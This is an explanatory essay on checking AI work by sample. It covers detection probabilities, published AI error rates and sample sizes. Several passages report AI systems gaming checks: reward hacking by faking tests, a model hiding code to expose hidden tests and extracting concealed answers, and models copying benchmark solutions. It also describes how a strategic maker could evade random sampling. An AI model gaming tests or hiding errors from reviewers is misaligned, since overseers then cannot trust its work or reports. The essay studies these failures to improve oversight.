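# Checking AI work by sample: how much assurance it gives

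## Why AI work is checked by sample, and what a check is for

Sampled checking means examining part of a body of work and then acting on the whole of it. Auditors do it with invoices, factories do it with parts, and people who hand work to AI systems now do it too, often without having decided to. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, credits Dodge and Romig with popularising the method, which the US military first applied to bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet uses it up, so testing every bullet would leave none to ship, while testing none would risk duds in battle. For AI work, the reasons that matter are the other two in the handbook: checking everything costs too much or takes too long.

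Suppose an AI agent fills in 1,000 records from invoices and gets 20 wrong, but nobody knows this yet. A reviewer has time to check 50. Each record is an *output*, one checkable unit of delegated work. The 1,000 records form the *batch*, which the client will accept or reject as a whole. The *error rate* is 2%, provided the client settled beforehand what counts as wrong. The *sampling fraction*, the share of outputs that the reviewer checks, is 5%. The reviewer's *sensitivity* is the chance that she recognises a wrong record as wrong when she checks it. Assume for now that this is 100%, though it is usually lower in practice.

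Sensitivity needs its own name because checking more items does not improve it. *AS 2315*, the audit sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates company auditors in the US, separates the risk that a sample misrepresents the whole from the risk that an auditor examines a misstatement and fails to recognize it. The second risk remains even if the auditor examines every item. A reviewer with 80% sensitivity who read all 1,000 records would still miss about four errors, so full review is an imperfect standard.

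Form-filling is also fairly well suited to full review. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, suggests that the cost of checking, rather than the frequency of error, may limit deployment. A tool saves money even if people review everything when checking an output is much cheaper than producing it, as in pulling fields out of documents, but not when checking costs nearly as much as deciding. So the client with the 1,000 records could perhaps afford more reviewers. Many others can't, and software is the clearest example.

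### Full review is giving way

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which colleagues can read and comment on before anyone merges it. The hosting platform logs who reviewed what, so researchers can track the decline in checking.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that AI should double each engineer's merged pull requests within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total volume grew by a factor of 3.1 and the pool of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

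Human review did not keep up with the doubled workload. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one human review comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The median reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month but roughly doubled the number of approvals given without comment.

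This company already checks by sample, though it never deliberately drew one. About a third of its changes reach the codebase without a human looking at them. Another half have only an approval with no comment, which could follow a careful reading or no reading at all. The fraction checked is therefore somewhere between 21% and 68%, depending on how many of those silent approvals count as checks.

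It's not clear that this did harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or fell slightly, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But they warn that reversals are a rough measure of quality, and miss many defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The firm was also unusually keen on AI and set no cap on tool budgets, so its speed-up is closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

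Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found a similar pattern in a wider survey, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They examined the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the nine months to June 2026. Among merged pull requests that a human had reviewed, they counted human comments per thousand lines of changed code. By June 2026 the rate was 46% of its early-2024 level for pull requests with no detectable AI use, and 36% for those with it. The share of pull requests that humans reviewed held up better, at nearly 80% for those without detected AI use. Among the 42 accounts they call fleet operators, which each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter, the reviewed share fell from around half to below 30%, though it fell less among projects active throughout.

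The comment rate halved mostly because pull requests grew, and to a lesser extent because reviewers wrote less. The study's monthly figures imply that the average reviewed pull request without detected AI use grew from roughly 350 changed lines in January 2024 to 600 in June 2026, while the average number of inline comments fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems about right. The paper also quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

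Review appears to be much less common elsewhere on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests in their dataset got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise reports that contributors closed most joint human-and-AI pull requests without explicit review, perhaps because these tended to be easy jobs. Bodkin and colleagues, by contrast, found that humans reviewed about 70% of merged AI-assisted changes. The results probably differ because the studies counted different projects, and prominent AI developers have more staff to review changes.

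Sampling can still be reasonable. Under the PCAOB's standard, whether it is justified depends on how the cost and time of examining everything compare with the consequences of a wrong conclusion. If that comparison doesn't justify sampling, the only alternative is to examine everything. In the software cases, though, nobody seems to have made the comparison.

### Two chances of finding an error

Suppose the reviewer picks her 50 records at random. There are two good answers to how likely she is to find an error, and they differ greatly.

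If a reviewer checks a random sample of 50 records out of 1,000 and catches every error in it, she has a 5% chance of finding any particular wrong record, such as one that sends a payment to the wrong account. This chance is the *per-error detection probability*. It equals the sampling fraction times the sensitivity, which is the probability that she catches an error in a record she checks.

We can now calculate the chance that she finds any error at all. The first record she draws is sound with probability 980/1,000. If it is, the second is sound with probability 979/999, and so on for fifty draws. Multiplying the fifty fractions gives about 0.355, the probability that every record she draws is sound, so she finds at least one of the 20 errors a little over 64% of the time. This chance is called the *batch detection probability*. With N outputs, of which m are wrong and k are checked, it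 equals 1 − C(N − m, k)/C(N, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) uses this formula for the chance that a random spot check of a compressed AI model's file exposes tampering.

If her sensitivity is 80% instead of 100%, the two figures drop to 4% and about 56%.

On average she finds one of the 20 errors and the other 19 remain, though "64%" can easily sound as if the check covers most of them.

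### Four jobs for a check

Which of the two numbers matters depends on what the client wants from the check, and there are at least four things a client might want.

One purpose of a check is to estimate the error rate. In an example from the PCAOB's standard, which uses the same sample and batch sizes, an auditor examines 50 items out of 1,000, finds overstatements of $3,000, and projects $60,000 for the whole. For the records, each error in the sample likewise represents twenty in the batch. The reviewer will find no errors about 35% of the time, exactly one about 38% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time, so her best guess will be zero errors, twenty, or at least forty. This estimate is rough, and a larger sample would improve it. The estimate needs a *known* detection probability, the same for every record or at least written down, but not necessarily a high one. A reviewer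 who picks suspicious-looking records will find more errors but get a worse estimate of the total.

Another job of a check is to decide whether to accept the batch. NIST's handbook stresses that this is a different task from estimating quality, and the relevant measure is the batch detection probability. If the client accepts whenever the sample is clean, a batch with 20 errors (2%) gets through about 35% of the time. PCAOB calls this kind of mistake the risk of incorrect acceptance, but it is only a mistake if the error rate is higher than the client can tolerate. A client who tolerates 3% of records being wrong should be happy to accept a batch at 2%. The same 50 checks would expose a batch with 100 errors (10%) more than 99% of the time. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models the same decision for a reader who checks a few claims in an AI-written document.

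A client may instead want to find and repair particular errors. Then the only figure that matters is the chance of catching each error, and 5% is very low. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes an AI system that proposes decisions one after another and an auditor who reviews some of them, aiming to limit the fraction of errors that escape review while reviewing as little as possible. With uniform random sampling at 5%, that fraction is 95%. Reducing it to 10% would mean checking 900 of the 1,000 records, which saves little work over checking them all. A check meant for repair therefore rarely samples at random. The auditor in that paper sees a confidence score beside each decision, as a clue to where the errors are. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors examine every item for which they cannot justify the sampling risk, such as one large enough to matter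 on its own, and sample from the rest.

Finally, a check can change how the maker works. NIST's page quotes Dodge in 1942 describing a system meant to protect the consumer and encourage producers to control their own quality, with inspection growing heavier as quality fell. The effect on the maker depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught, and on what it gains if missed and loses if caught. If a single discovery is enough to lose the contract, a contractor who cuts one corner in the 1,000 records has a 5% chance of losing it, and one who cuts twenty has a 64% chance. Bodkin and colleagues hope for some of this effect from their comprehension audits, in which engineers must explain AI-assisted work to an auditor and development stops if they can't. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking of their own. But they present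 this effect as a secondary benefit and have not yet tried the audits at a laboratory.

### Accidental and strategic errors

Unlike ordinary slips, the contractor's cut corners may depend on how the work is checked. An *accidental error* is one whose location does not depend on where the checker will look, as when an agent reads a smudged 3 as an 8. A *strategic error* is an error or shortcut that benefits its maker if missed, and whose frequency or location may change in response to the checking. An agent makes strategic errors if its training rewarded finished records and it fills illegible fields with plausible guesses.

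Auditors draw a similar line between fraud and error, which PCAOB's *AS 2401* distinguishes mainly by whether the underlying act was intentional. For AI systems, defining the line by payoff and response is more convenient because nobody then has to settle whether a model meant to deceive. Bodkin and colleagues' examples include a misunderstood requirement, which is accidental, and reward hacking, which is strategic. In reward hacking, a model earns its score without properly doing the task, by leaving an implementation incomplete or faking tests.

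Random sampling can work even when someone chooses where to place the errors. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, an adversary picks which parts of the file to alter, and the formula still holds because the checker draws at random and the adversary can't predict the draw. This protection is lost if the draw is predictable. PCAOB's illustration takes every twentieth item, which is fine for accidental errors such as smudged digits, but a maker who knows the starting point can alter any of the 950 records outside the sample without the check detecting it.

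Random sampling still leaves the maker two other ways to evade the check. It can make fewer, more valuable errors, since a single altered record escapes 95% of the time. It can also make its errors look right, so the reviewer is less likely to catch them even when they are sampled.

A misread digit needs correcting, but an invented value also casts doubt on every other field that was hard to read. The PCAOB's sampling standard draws a similar distinction for audits, where discovering fraud ordinarily calls for a broader look at the implications than discovering an error does.

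### Whether a modest chance is enough

Most clients cannot make detection certain, so they need to know whether a *meaningful detection probability* is enough. This is a chance of detection well short of certainty but large enough to change behaviour or to expose a repeated fault before it does much harm. Whether it is enough depends on the job, and changing the details of the running example can change the answer.

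Suppose the 20 wrong records share a cause, because the agent swapped day and month on one supplier's invoices. Finding one error then leads the reviewer to the other 19, so the 64% chance of finding an error is close to the chance of repairing them all. If the agent produces a similar batch with the same fault every week, a modest check is enough, because the fault has less than a 5% chance of going undetected in three weekly samples.

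Suppose instead that the 20 errors are unrelated, and one of them is the payment to the wrong account. The check has a 5% chance of stopping that payment. If it misses the payment, next week's sample will be too late to stop it, and even an accurate estimate of the error rate won't recover the money.

If the errors are shortcuts, the effect of checking depends on more than the arithmetic. A human contractor who expects inspections may take fewer shortcuts even if only 5% of the work is checked, provided they have enough to lose. An AI agent that starts each batch with no record of the last has no such reason to change unless someone tells it about the checks or trains it on the results.

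## How often AI work is wrong, and how its errors are spread

The running example assumes that 20 of the 1,000 records are wrong. A real client doesn't know this number, and has to decide what counts as an error before estimating it. Published error rates for AI work range from about four in 100,000 to more than half. Much of that range comes from differences in what researchers counted as errors and how they looked for them.

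### What counts as an error

The error rate can differ tenfold depending on whether it counts wrong records or wrong fields. If 20 of 1,000 records are wrong, and each record has ten fields but each wrong one has only one bad field, then 2% of the records are wrong but only 0.2% of the fields. An agent that gets each field wrong 2% of the time, independently, will make an error in about 18% of such records. Either unit works, as long as the client compares the error rate with a limit set in the same unit.

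Checkers of agents' work can also choose whether to count missteps or wrong results. *When to Intervene?* (2026) draws on 1,259 logs of AI agents that browsed the web and edited documents and spreadsheets. The agents made 1,403 errors and recovered from 725 of them, a little over half, by themselves. A client who receives only the finished spreadsheet can usually ignore an error that the agent has repaired, unless it did harm along the way, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

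The client also needs a standard of correctness that two reviewers would apply in the same way. Reviewers can easily check whether a date matches the invoice, but they may disagree about whether a standing desk is furniture or equipment. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) treats errors from such ambiguity as a property of the task, largely unavoidable whoever does the labelling. It proposes a small test with human annotators to estimate how ambiguous the task is. If two careful people disagree about 3% of the category fields, the client can learn very little from a measured error rate of 2% in those fields.

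Acceptance is a convenient measure of whether AI work is correct, because software platforms log it automatically, but it is a poor one that can overstate or understate how often the work is wrong. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined the discussions of 306 rejected AI fixes and found that the most common kind of reason was that the fix was no longer relevant, while only 5.6% were rejected because the fix was incorrect. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites another study in which 35.7% of rejected pull requests were clear failures by the agent. The figures differ widely, probably because many rejections come with no stated reason and researchers have to guess, but both imply that most rejections were not due to errors in the work.

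Accepted work can be faulty too. Developers merged 73.5% of the AI-written changes in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026), and many of those changes introduced new warnings from Pylint, a program that flags questionable Python code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 attempts by AI agents to speed up software. Projects accepted 73% of the attempts by Codex, Claude Code and Jules, and 30% of those by Devin. But when a project merged work by Codex or Claude Code, the person who had started the agent did the merging more than 80% of the time, usually within minutes and without a review. Such an acceptance rate therefore partly reflects who had permission to merge.

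Errors also differ in severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) grades agents' errors from 0 to 10, with repeated failures in the middle, exposure of personal data higher up, and destruction of data at the top. The grade depends on context, since deleting a table is harmless in a test database. An AI model does the grading, so the grades also contain errors. For the 1,000 records, three grades would probably be enough: a misspelt street name, a mistake that takes someone an hour to fix, and a payment to the wrong account. The client should write these down before anyone draws the sample, because a reviewer who has found errors close to a deadline has a motive to call them minor.

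### Invented citations

Citations are among the easiest AI outputs to check, because a work with the cited title either exists or doesn't. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a large audit of citations in *The Lancet* in 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, they scanned the openly licensed part of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers, from January 2023 to February 2026. Their software compared 97.1 million references with bibliographic databases. It flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated because none of four databases had a work with the claimed title.

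Overall, about one reference in 24,000 was fabricated, and about one paper in 880 had a fabricated reference. The share of papers affected rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The figure that news reports quote most, 56.9 per 10,000 papers in early 2026, counts fabricated references, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. About 36 per 10,000 papers were affected.

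Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated much higher rates. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before or without peer review. Some references always fail to match a database because of odd formatting or obscure sources, and the share that failed was steady until ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They treated this share as a baseline and attributed the rise above it to AI. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which holds mainly social science and law. They estimate that about 147,000 invented references entered these four collections in 2025.

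Two studies of the same archive, PubMed Central, give rates of fabricated references that differ by a factor of about 20. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025, which is 0.013% of references at about 39 checked references per paper. Zhao and colleagues estimate 0.27% for a few months earlier.

Most of the gap probably comes from which references each team examined. The Lancet team verified only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded some 28 million others, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). An invented paper has no PubMed identifier, so a reference to one could enter the audit only if it carried an identifier belonging to something else. The team also filtered out doubtful cases before calling any reference fabricated. They found that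 91% of flagged references really were fabricated, but they didn't measure how many fabrications the software missed. Zhao and colleagues don't identify individual fake references. Anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate their estimate, though they consider it a lower bound because their matching is lenient. Their estimate is likely closer to the true rate, but the Lancet audit is more useful to an editor who wants a list of papers to correct.

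Neither study counts citations to real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for. Zhao and colleagues believe these errors are more common and much harder to detect. A client who checks only that each source exists will also miss them, and so will underestimate the error rate.

Both studies also measure only the fabrications that remained after authors, and often editors, had a chance to remove them. Raw output has been far worse, at least from older models. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, from 2023, reviews six earlier studies in which 51% of 732 citations were fabricated. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fabricated 35 of 176 citations (20%). Someone who takes citations straight from a model should expect a fabrication rate closer to these than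 to the rate in published papers, although newer models that search the web may do much better.

Consultants have delivered AI work containing errors to paying clients. In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of the price of a $290,000 government report on the welfare system (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Christopher Rudge, a welfare academic, had found references to works that don't exist. NDTV reports that the revised version left out more than a dozen of these references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. Newsday reports that Rudge found up to 20 errors, and that the new version disclosed the use of an AI model. The government department said the report's substance and recommendations were unchanged.

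So the report had about 20 errors by Rudge's standard and none that mattered by the department's. Rudge also noticed that the revised version replaced an invented reference with five, six or more real ones. That is a reason to side with him, because a claim that rested on a known source would have needed only that source.

### Code that passes its tests

Many published error rates for AI code are the share of tasks on which the code fails automated tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied how reliable a pass is. It used AI-written fixes for SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source projects. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 of the fixes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the fixes that had passed the tests.

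That "half" includes a correction. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written fixes that the same projects had accepted in the past, and they approved only 68%, so METR divided the AI's approval rates by 0.68. Before this correction, maintainers approved AI fixes at between a third and a half of the rate at which the tests passed them. The 68% matters for anyone who samples work of this kind, because experienced reviewers rejected nearly a third of the work that had previously been accepted.

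The maintainers' reasons included poor style, damage to other code and failure to solve the problem. A client who only wants working software would count fewer of these as errors. The newest model METR tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025, and the models had one attempt with no feedback, so the figure is a poor guide to how often maintainers would reject a current agent's work. The gap between passing a test and satisfying a maintainer may well persist, since the tests check only behaviour that someone thought to test.

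Sometimes the tests themselves are wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final call. They judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The true number could be higher, because nobody looked closely at the 445 tasks that the filter passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

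The faults can push the error rate up or down. Some tests demand details that the instructions never mention, so they fail correct work, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. In eight months, the best pass rate on the benchmark had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. A model that solved every sound task would still have needed to pass at least 56 of the broken ones to reach that score, or 105 by the engineers' count. Those passes could be good work, lucky guesses or incomplete fixes, and there is no way to tell which from the score.

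### Cheating, and work without tests

A model can also pass a test without doing the task. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it does better on a task by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods that the task forbids. In one strategic error, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that contained the answer.

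METR published no percentage, but it showed how much depends on the scoring rule. It tried to estimate the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Discarding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an error range too wide to be useful. METR considers none of these a robust measurement. It also warns that the wording of the instructions can change how often a model cheats, so even the ranking may not carry over to other work. OpenAI had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says this changed none of its conclusions.

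Open-ended research has no tests for an agent to pass or cheat on, so *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) relied on human reviewers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The conclusions didn't follow from the evidence, and the agents had presented weak negative results from small datasets as real findings.

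Both papers failed, but two papers are too few to give a reliable error rate. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But bias is unlikely to explain the verdict, because the agents had sought reviews from AI tools throughout, and their own review process never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar result. The error rate also depends on what is graded. The agents did all the engineering without help, and would have scored well if Kirgis and colleagues had graded working experiments instead of whole papers.

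### Errors bunch together

A reviewer who checks only some outputs needs to know how errors are distributed as well as how common they are. In the Lancet audit, they were very unevenly spread. If the 4,046 fabricated references had been distributed independently across the 2.47 million papers, about three papers would have contained more than one. In fact, 246 papers contained three or more. Longer reference lists and the rising trend would explain only a little of this clustering. The worst case that The Decoder describes is a urology paper in which 18 of the 30 checked references were fabricated, all closely matched to the paper's narrow subject. Two authors shared eleven papers in one surgical journal, with a total of 15 fabricated references.

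A paper with one invented reference is much more likely than average to have another, but most affected papers have only one or two (91% in the Lancet audit). Zhao and colleagues reject the idea that a few very bad papers account for the problem. In their data, most of the growth came from papers where under a tenth of the references failed to match.

One pattern is much easier to catch than the other. A reader who looks up five random references will find a fake more than 99% of the time in the urology paper, but only 10% of the time in a paper with one fake among 50 references. Because errors cluster, 50 references from one paper provide less evidence about a whole journal than 50 from different papers.

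Errors also bunch within records, in certain types of field. *Who Fails Where?* (2026), the closest published match to the running example, tested a small open model, gpt-oss:20b, on extracting data from ultrasound reports into fixed fields. The model got 97.3% of date fields and 92.7% of numeric fields right. It did worse on free text and on categories, where it left things out or used inconsistent terms. An invoice agent might well struggle with the same types of field, though ultrasound reports are harder to read than most invoices.

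Some items are hard for every model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged about 1,000 items with known answers, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more of their errors when they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. So a client who runs the invoices through two good models and checks only the disagreements will miss some errors, which will tend to be on the difficult records. Models seem less likely to invent the same citation than to misread a blurred invoice in the same way, because there are many more titles to invent than likely misreadings. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that when at least three models gave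 the same citation, it was accurate 95.6% of the time.

### One fault can repeat through a batch

Many of the errors in a batch may have the same cause. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes random errors, which vary unpredictably from item to item, from systematic errors, which push the labels consistently in one direction. An unclear instruction can easily cause systematic errors. If the client tells the agent to enter "the total" and one supplier's invoices show two totals, with and without tax, the agent may enter the wrong one every time.

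People also repeat the same error. In *Who Fails Where?*, the human who extracted the same ultrasound data often read a three-part measurement correctly but didn't split it across the three fields the form required. This looks like one repeated misunderstanding of the form rather than many lapses of attention.

Running the agent again helps little. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had seven open models judge each of 250 items several times, and found that the repeated judgments agreed too strongly to be treated as independent evidence. It covers one type of task, so its results may not hold for others. There is also little direct measurement of how often one bad instruction spoils a large part of a batch. It is easy to see how this could happen, though, and some of the broken SWE-bench Pro tasks have prompts that point every model towards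 the wrong behaviour.

### The rate changes with the model and the task

GPT-4o's 20% fabrication rate was an average over three subjects. The model invented 6% of its citations on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. On binge eating disorder, it invented 17% when asked for a general review and 46% when asked for a specialised one. The samples are small (the 46% is 11 of 24 citations), but a user who had tested the model only on depression would have badly underestimated the rate for the other two disorders.

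A new model changes both the number and the kind of errors. In METR's study of code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable fixes than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more fixes that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. The number of errors in circulation can rise even as models improve. Fabricated references in biomedical papers increased more than twelvefold between 2023 and early 2026, while AI models were improving quickly and more authors were probably using them.

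For these reasons, no published rate can replace a check of a new batch. At the rates above, 1,000 outputs would contain anywhere from a small fraction of one error to about 500. Even the ultrasound study, the closest match, covers one small model, one kind of document and one set of fields. Researchers also tend to measure errors that are easy to recognise, such as missing titles and failed tests, and have published much less about errors that look right.

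The studies are still useful for planning. They suggest that the reviewer should expect errors in free-text fields and in invoices from particular suppliers, and should treat a second identical mistake as a sign of a common cause. The client's own past batches are a better guide to the error rate than any published figure, until the agent's developer updates the model or a new supplier starts sending invoices.

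## How many outputs to check

To choose a sample size, the client has to decide what error rate the check should be able to detect and how likely it should be to detect that rate. The client doesn't need to know the actual error rate. The figures in this section assume a perfect reviewer, with a sensitivity of 100%, so real reviewers need larger samples.

### From an error rate to a sample size

If a share p of the outputs is wrong, an output picked at random is correct with probability 1 − p. The chance that n independent picks are all correct is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one wrong output is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 50 checks at an error rate of 2%, this is 1 − 0.98^50, or 63.6%.

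The exact formula, which multiplies the chances of fifty sound draws in turn, gives 64.5% for the 1,000 records. The simple formula is slightly off because it assumes that the reviewer puts each record back before drawing the next. She doesn't, so each sound record she removes slightly raises the share of errors among the rest. The simple formula therefore always understates the chance of finding an error a little, but the two results are close when the sample is a small part of the batch.

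Solving the simple formula for n gives the number of checks needed for a detection probability D: n = ln(1 − D)/ln(1 − p), rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Error rate | 50% detection | 90% detection | 95% detection | 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 2% | 35 | 114 | 149 | 228 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |

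Halving the error rate roughly doubles the work. For 95% detection, the sample size is close to 3 divided by the error rate.

In the running example, the reviewer would need about 149 checks by the simple formula, or 138 by the exact one, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Each further check adds less to that chance than the one before. By the simple formula, the first 50 checks bring it to 64%, the next 50 add 23 percentage points, and another 50 add only 8. A reviewer who checks 149 records would find about three of the 20 errors on average.

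The simple formula fails when the batch contains only one or two errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, the 1,000 records contain one error, and the table gives 2,995 checks when the exact number is 950.

The size of the batch has little effect on the chance of finding an error. At an error rate of 2%, 50 checks find at least one error 64.5% of the time in a batch of 1,000, 63.7% in a batch of 10,000 and 63.6% in a batch of a million. Auditors work on the same basis. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard ISA 530, lists the number of items in a large population as having a negligible effect on sample size.

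Checking 5% of everything is a poor rule for judging batches. At an error rate of 2%, checking 5% of a batch of 100 means five checks and a 10% chance of finding an error. In a batch of 10,000, it means 500 checks and near certainty of finding one, but a third as many checks would give the client most of that assurance. A fixed percentage makes more sense for catching particular errors, since the chance of catching any one of them equals the percentage checked.

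### Reading a clean sample

Suppose the reviewer checks her 50 records and finds no errors. She can use the same formula in reverse to put an upper limit on the batch's likely error rate. If the error rate is p, the probability of finding no errors in a sample of n records is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the highest error rate at which this probability is still 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 50 records with no errors, the bound is 5.8%. For a batch of 1,000, the exact formula gives a bound of 56 wrong records, all among the 950 unchecked ones.

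The rule of three, a well-known shortcut, puts the bound at 3/n, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The bound is 6% for 50 checks, 3% for 100 and 1% for 300. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in a series of more than 30 patients. In smaller samples the rule gives too high a bound. For ten clean checks it gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%. Richard Browne, a hospital statistician, proposed 3/(n + 1.7) instead, which is within about 1% of the exact bound even for samples as small as three.

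The 95% means that if a batch has an error rate of 5.8% or more, a random sample of 50 will contain no errors at most one time in twenty. The chance that the batch in hand has an error rate below 5.8% is a different quantity, because it also depends on what the client knew before the check.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much prior knowledge can matter, using an example from a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Radiologists use a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167 patients. The rule of three puts its risk at up to 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. But this is no evidence that the new agent is more dangerous, because even at the old agent's rate there would be a 78% chance of no reactions in 167 patients.

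Winkler and colleagues instead start with a prior, a statement of how likely each possible rate is before the data come in. Their prior has the old agent's risk as its average and gives a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the estimated risk is 0.022% and the 95% limit is 0.11%. The limit is far more believable than 1.8%, but the estimate is somewhat suspect. A result that was likely anyway cut it to a seventh of its starting value, because the prior puts most of its weight on rates very close to zero. A client who uses a prior should check whether the conclusion changes under a few different ones.

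For the invoice records, past batches can supply the prior. Suppose nine batches in ten have the usual error rate of 2%, and one in ten has a fault that raises the rate to 10%. A sample of 50 records is clean, meaning it contains no errors, about 35% of the time for a usual batch and 0.4% of the time for a faulty one. A clean sample therefore lowers the probability that the batch is faulty from 10% to about 0.1%. But if the client thinks error rates of 1% and 2% are equally likely, a clean sample raises the probability of the 1% rate only to 63%. Checking 50 records is thus much more useful for detecting serious faults than for telling a good batch from a mediocre one.

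It's also a mistake to use the upper bound as an estimate. Winkler and colleagues became interested in the problem when the newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder. The test had given about 13,000 correct negatives and no false alarms. Using the rule of three's upper bound as the false-alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while their best estimate of the rate gave 5.3%, so the seemingly cautious figure made the disorder seem less likely.

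*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises another problem, which is that adding bounds together gives a total that is too pessimistic. Suppose an agent makes three kinds of error, and a reviewer does 50 separate checks for each kind and finds no errors. Each kind then has a 95% bound of 5.8%, and the three bounds add up to about 17%. But if all three error rates were that high, all 150 checks would be very unlikely to come back clean, so the 95% bound on the total is only 5.9%.

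A clean sample is evidence only about the population the reviewer drew it from. Under the PCAOB's standard, auditors can't find omitted transactions by sampling the recorded ones, so they have to sample a source that would include them, such as shipping documents. If the agent skipped 30 invoices, no sample of its 1,000 records will reveal that. The reviewer would have to sample the invoices and look for the matching records.

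The bound rises to 9.1% if the reviewer finds one error in 50 checks, and to 12.1% with two. A record that the reviewer can't check, perhaps because someone lost the invoice, should also count as an error. Auditors apply this rule when they test controls (the procedures that a company's staff must follow) and no suitable alternative check exists. Under IAASA's text, auditors may dismiss an error as a one-off only in "extremely rare circumstances", after extra work has made them highly certain that the rest of the population is unaffected.

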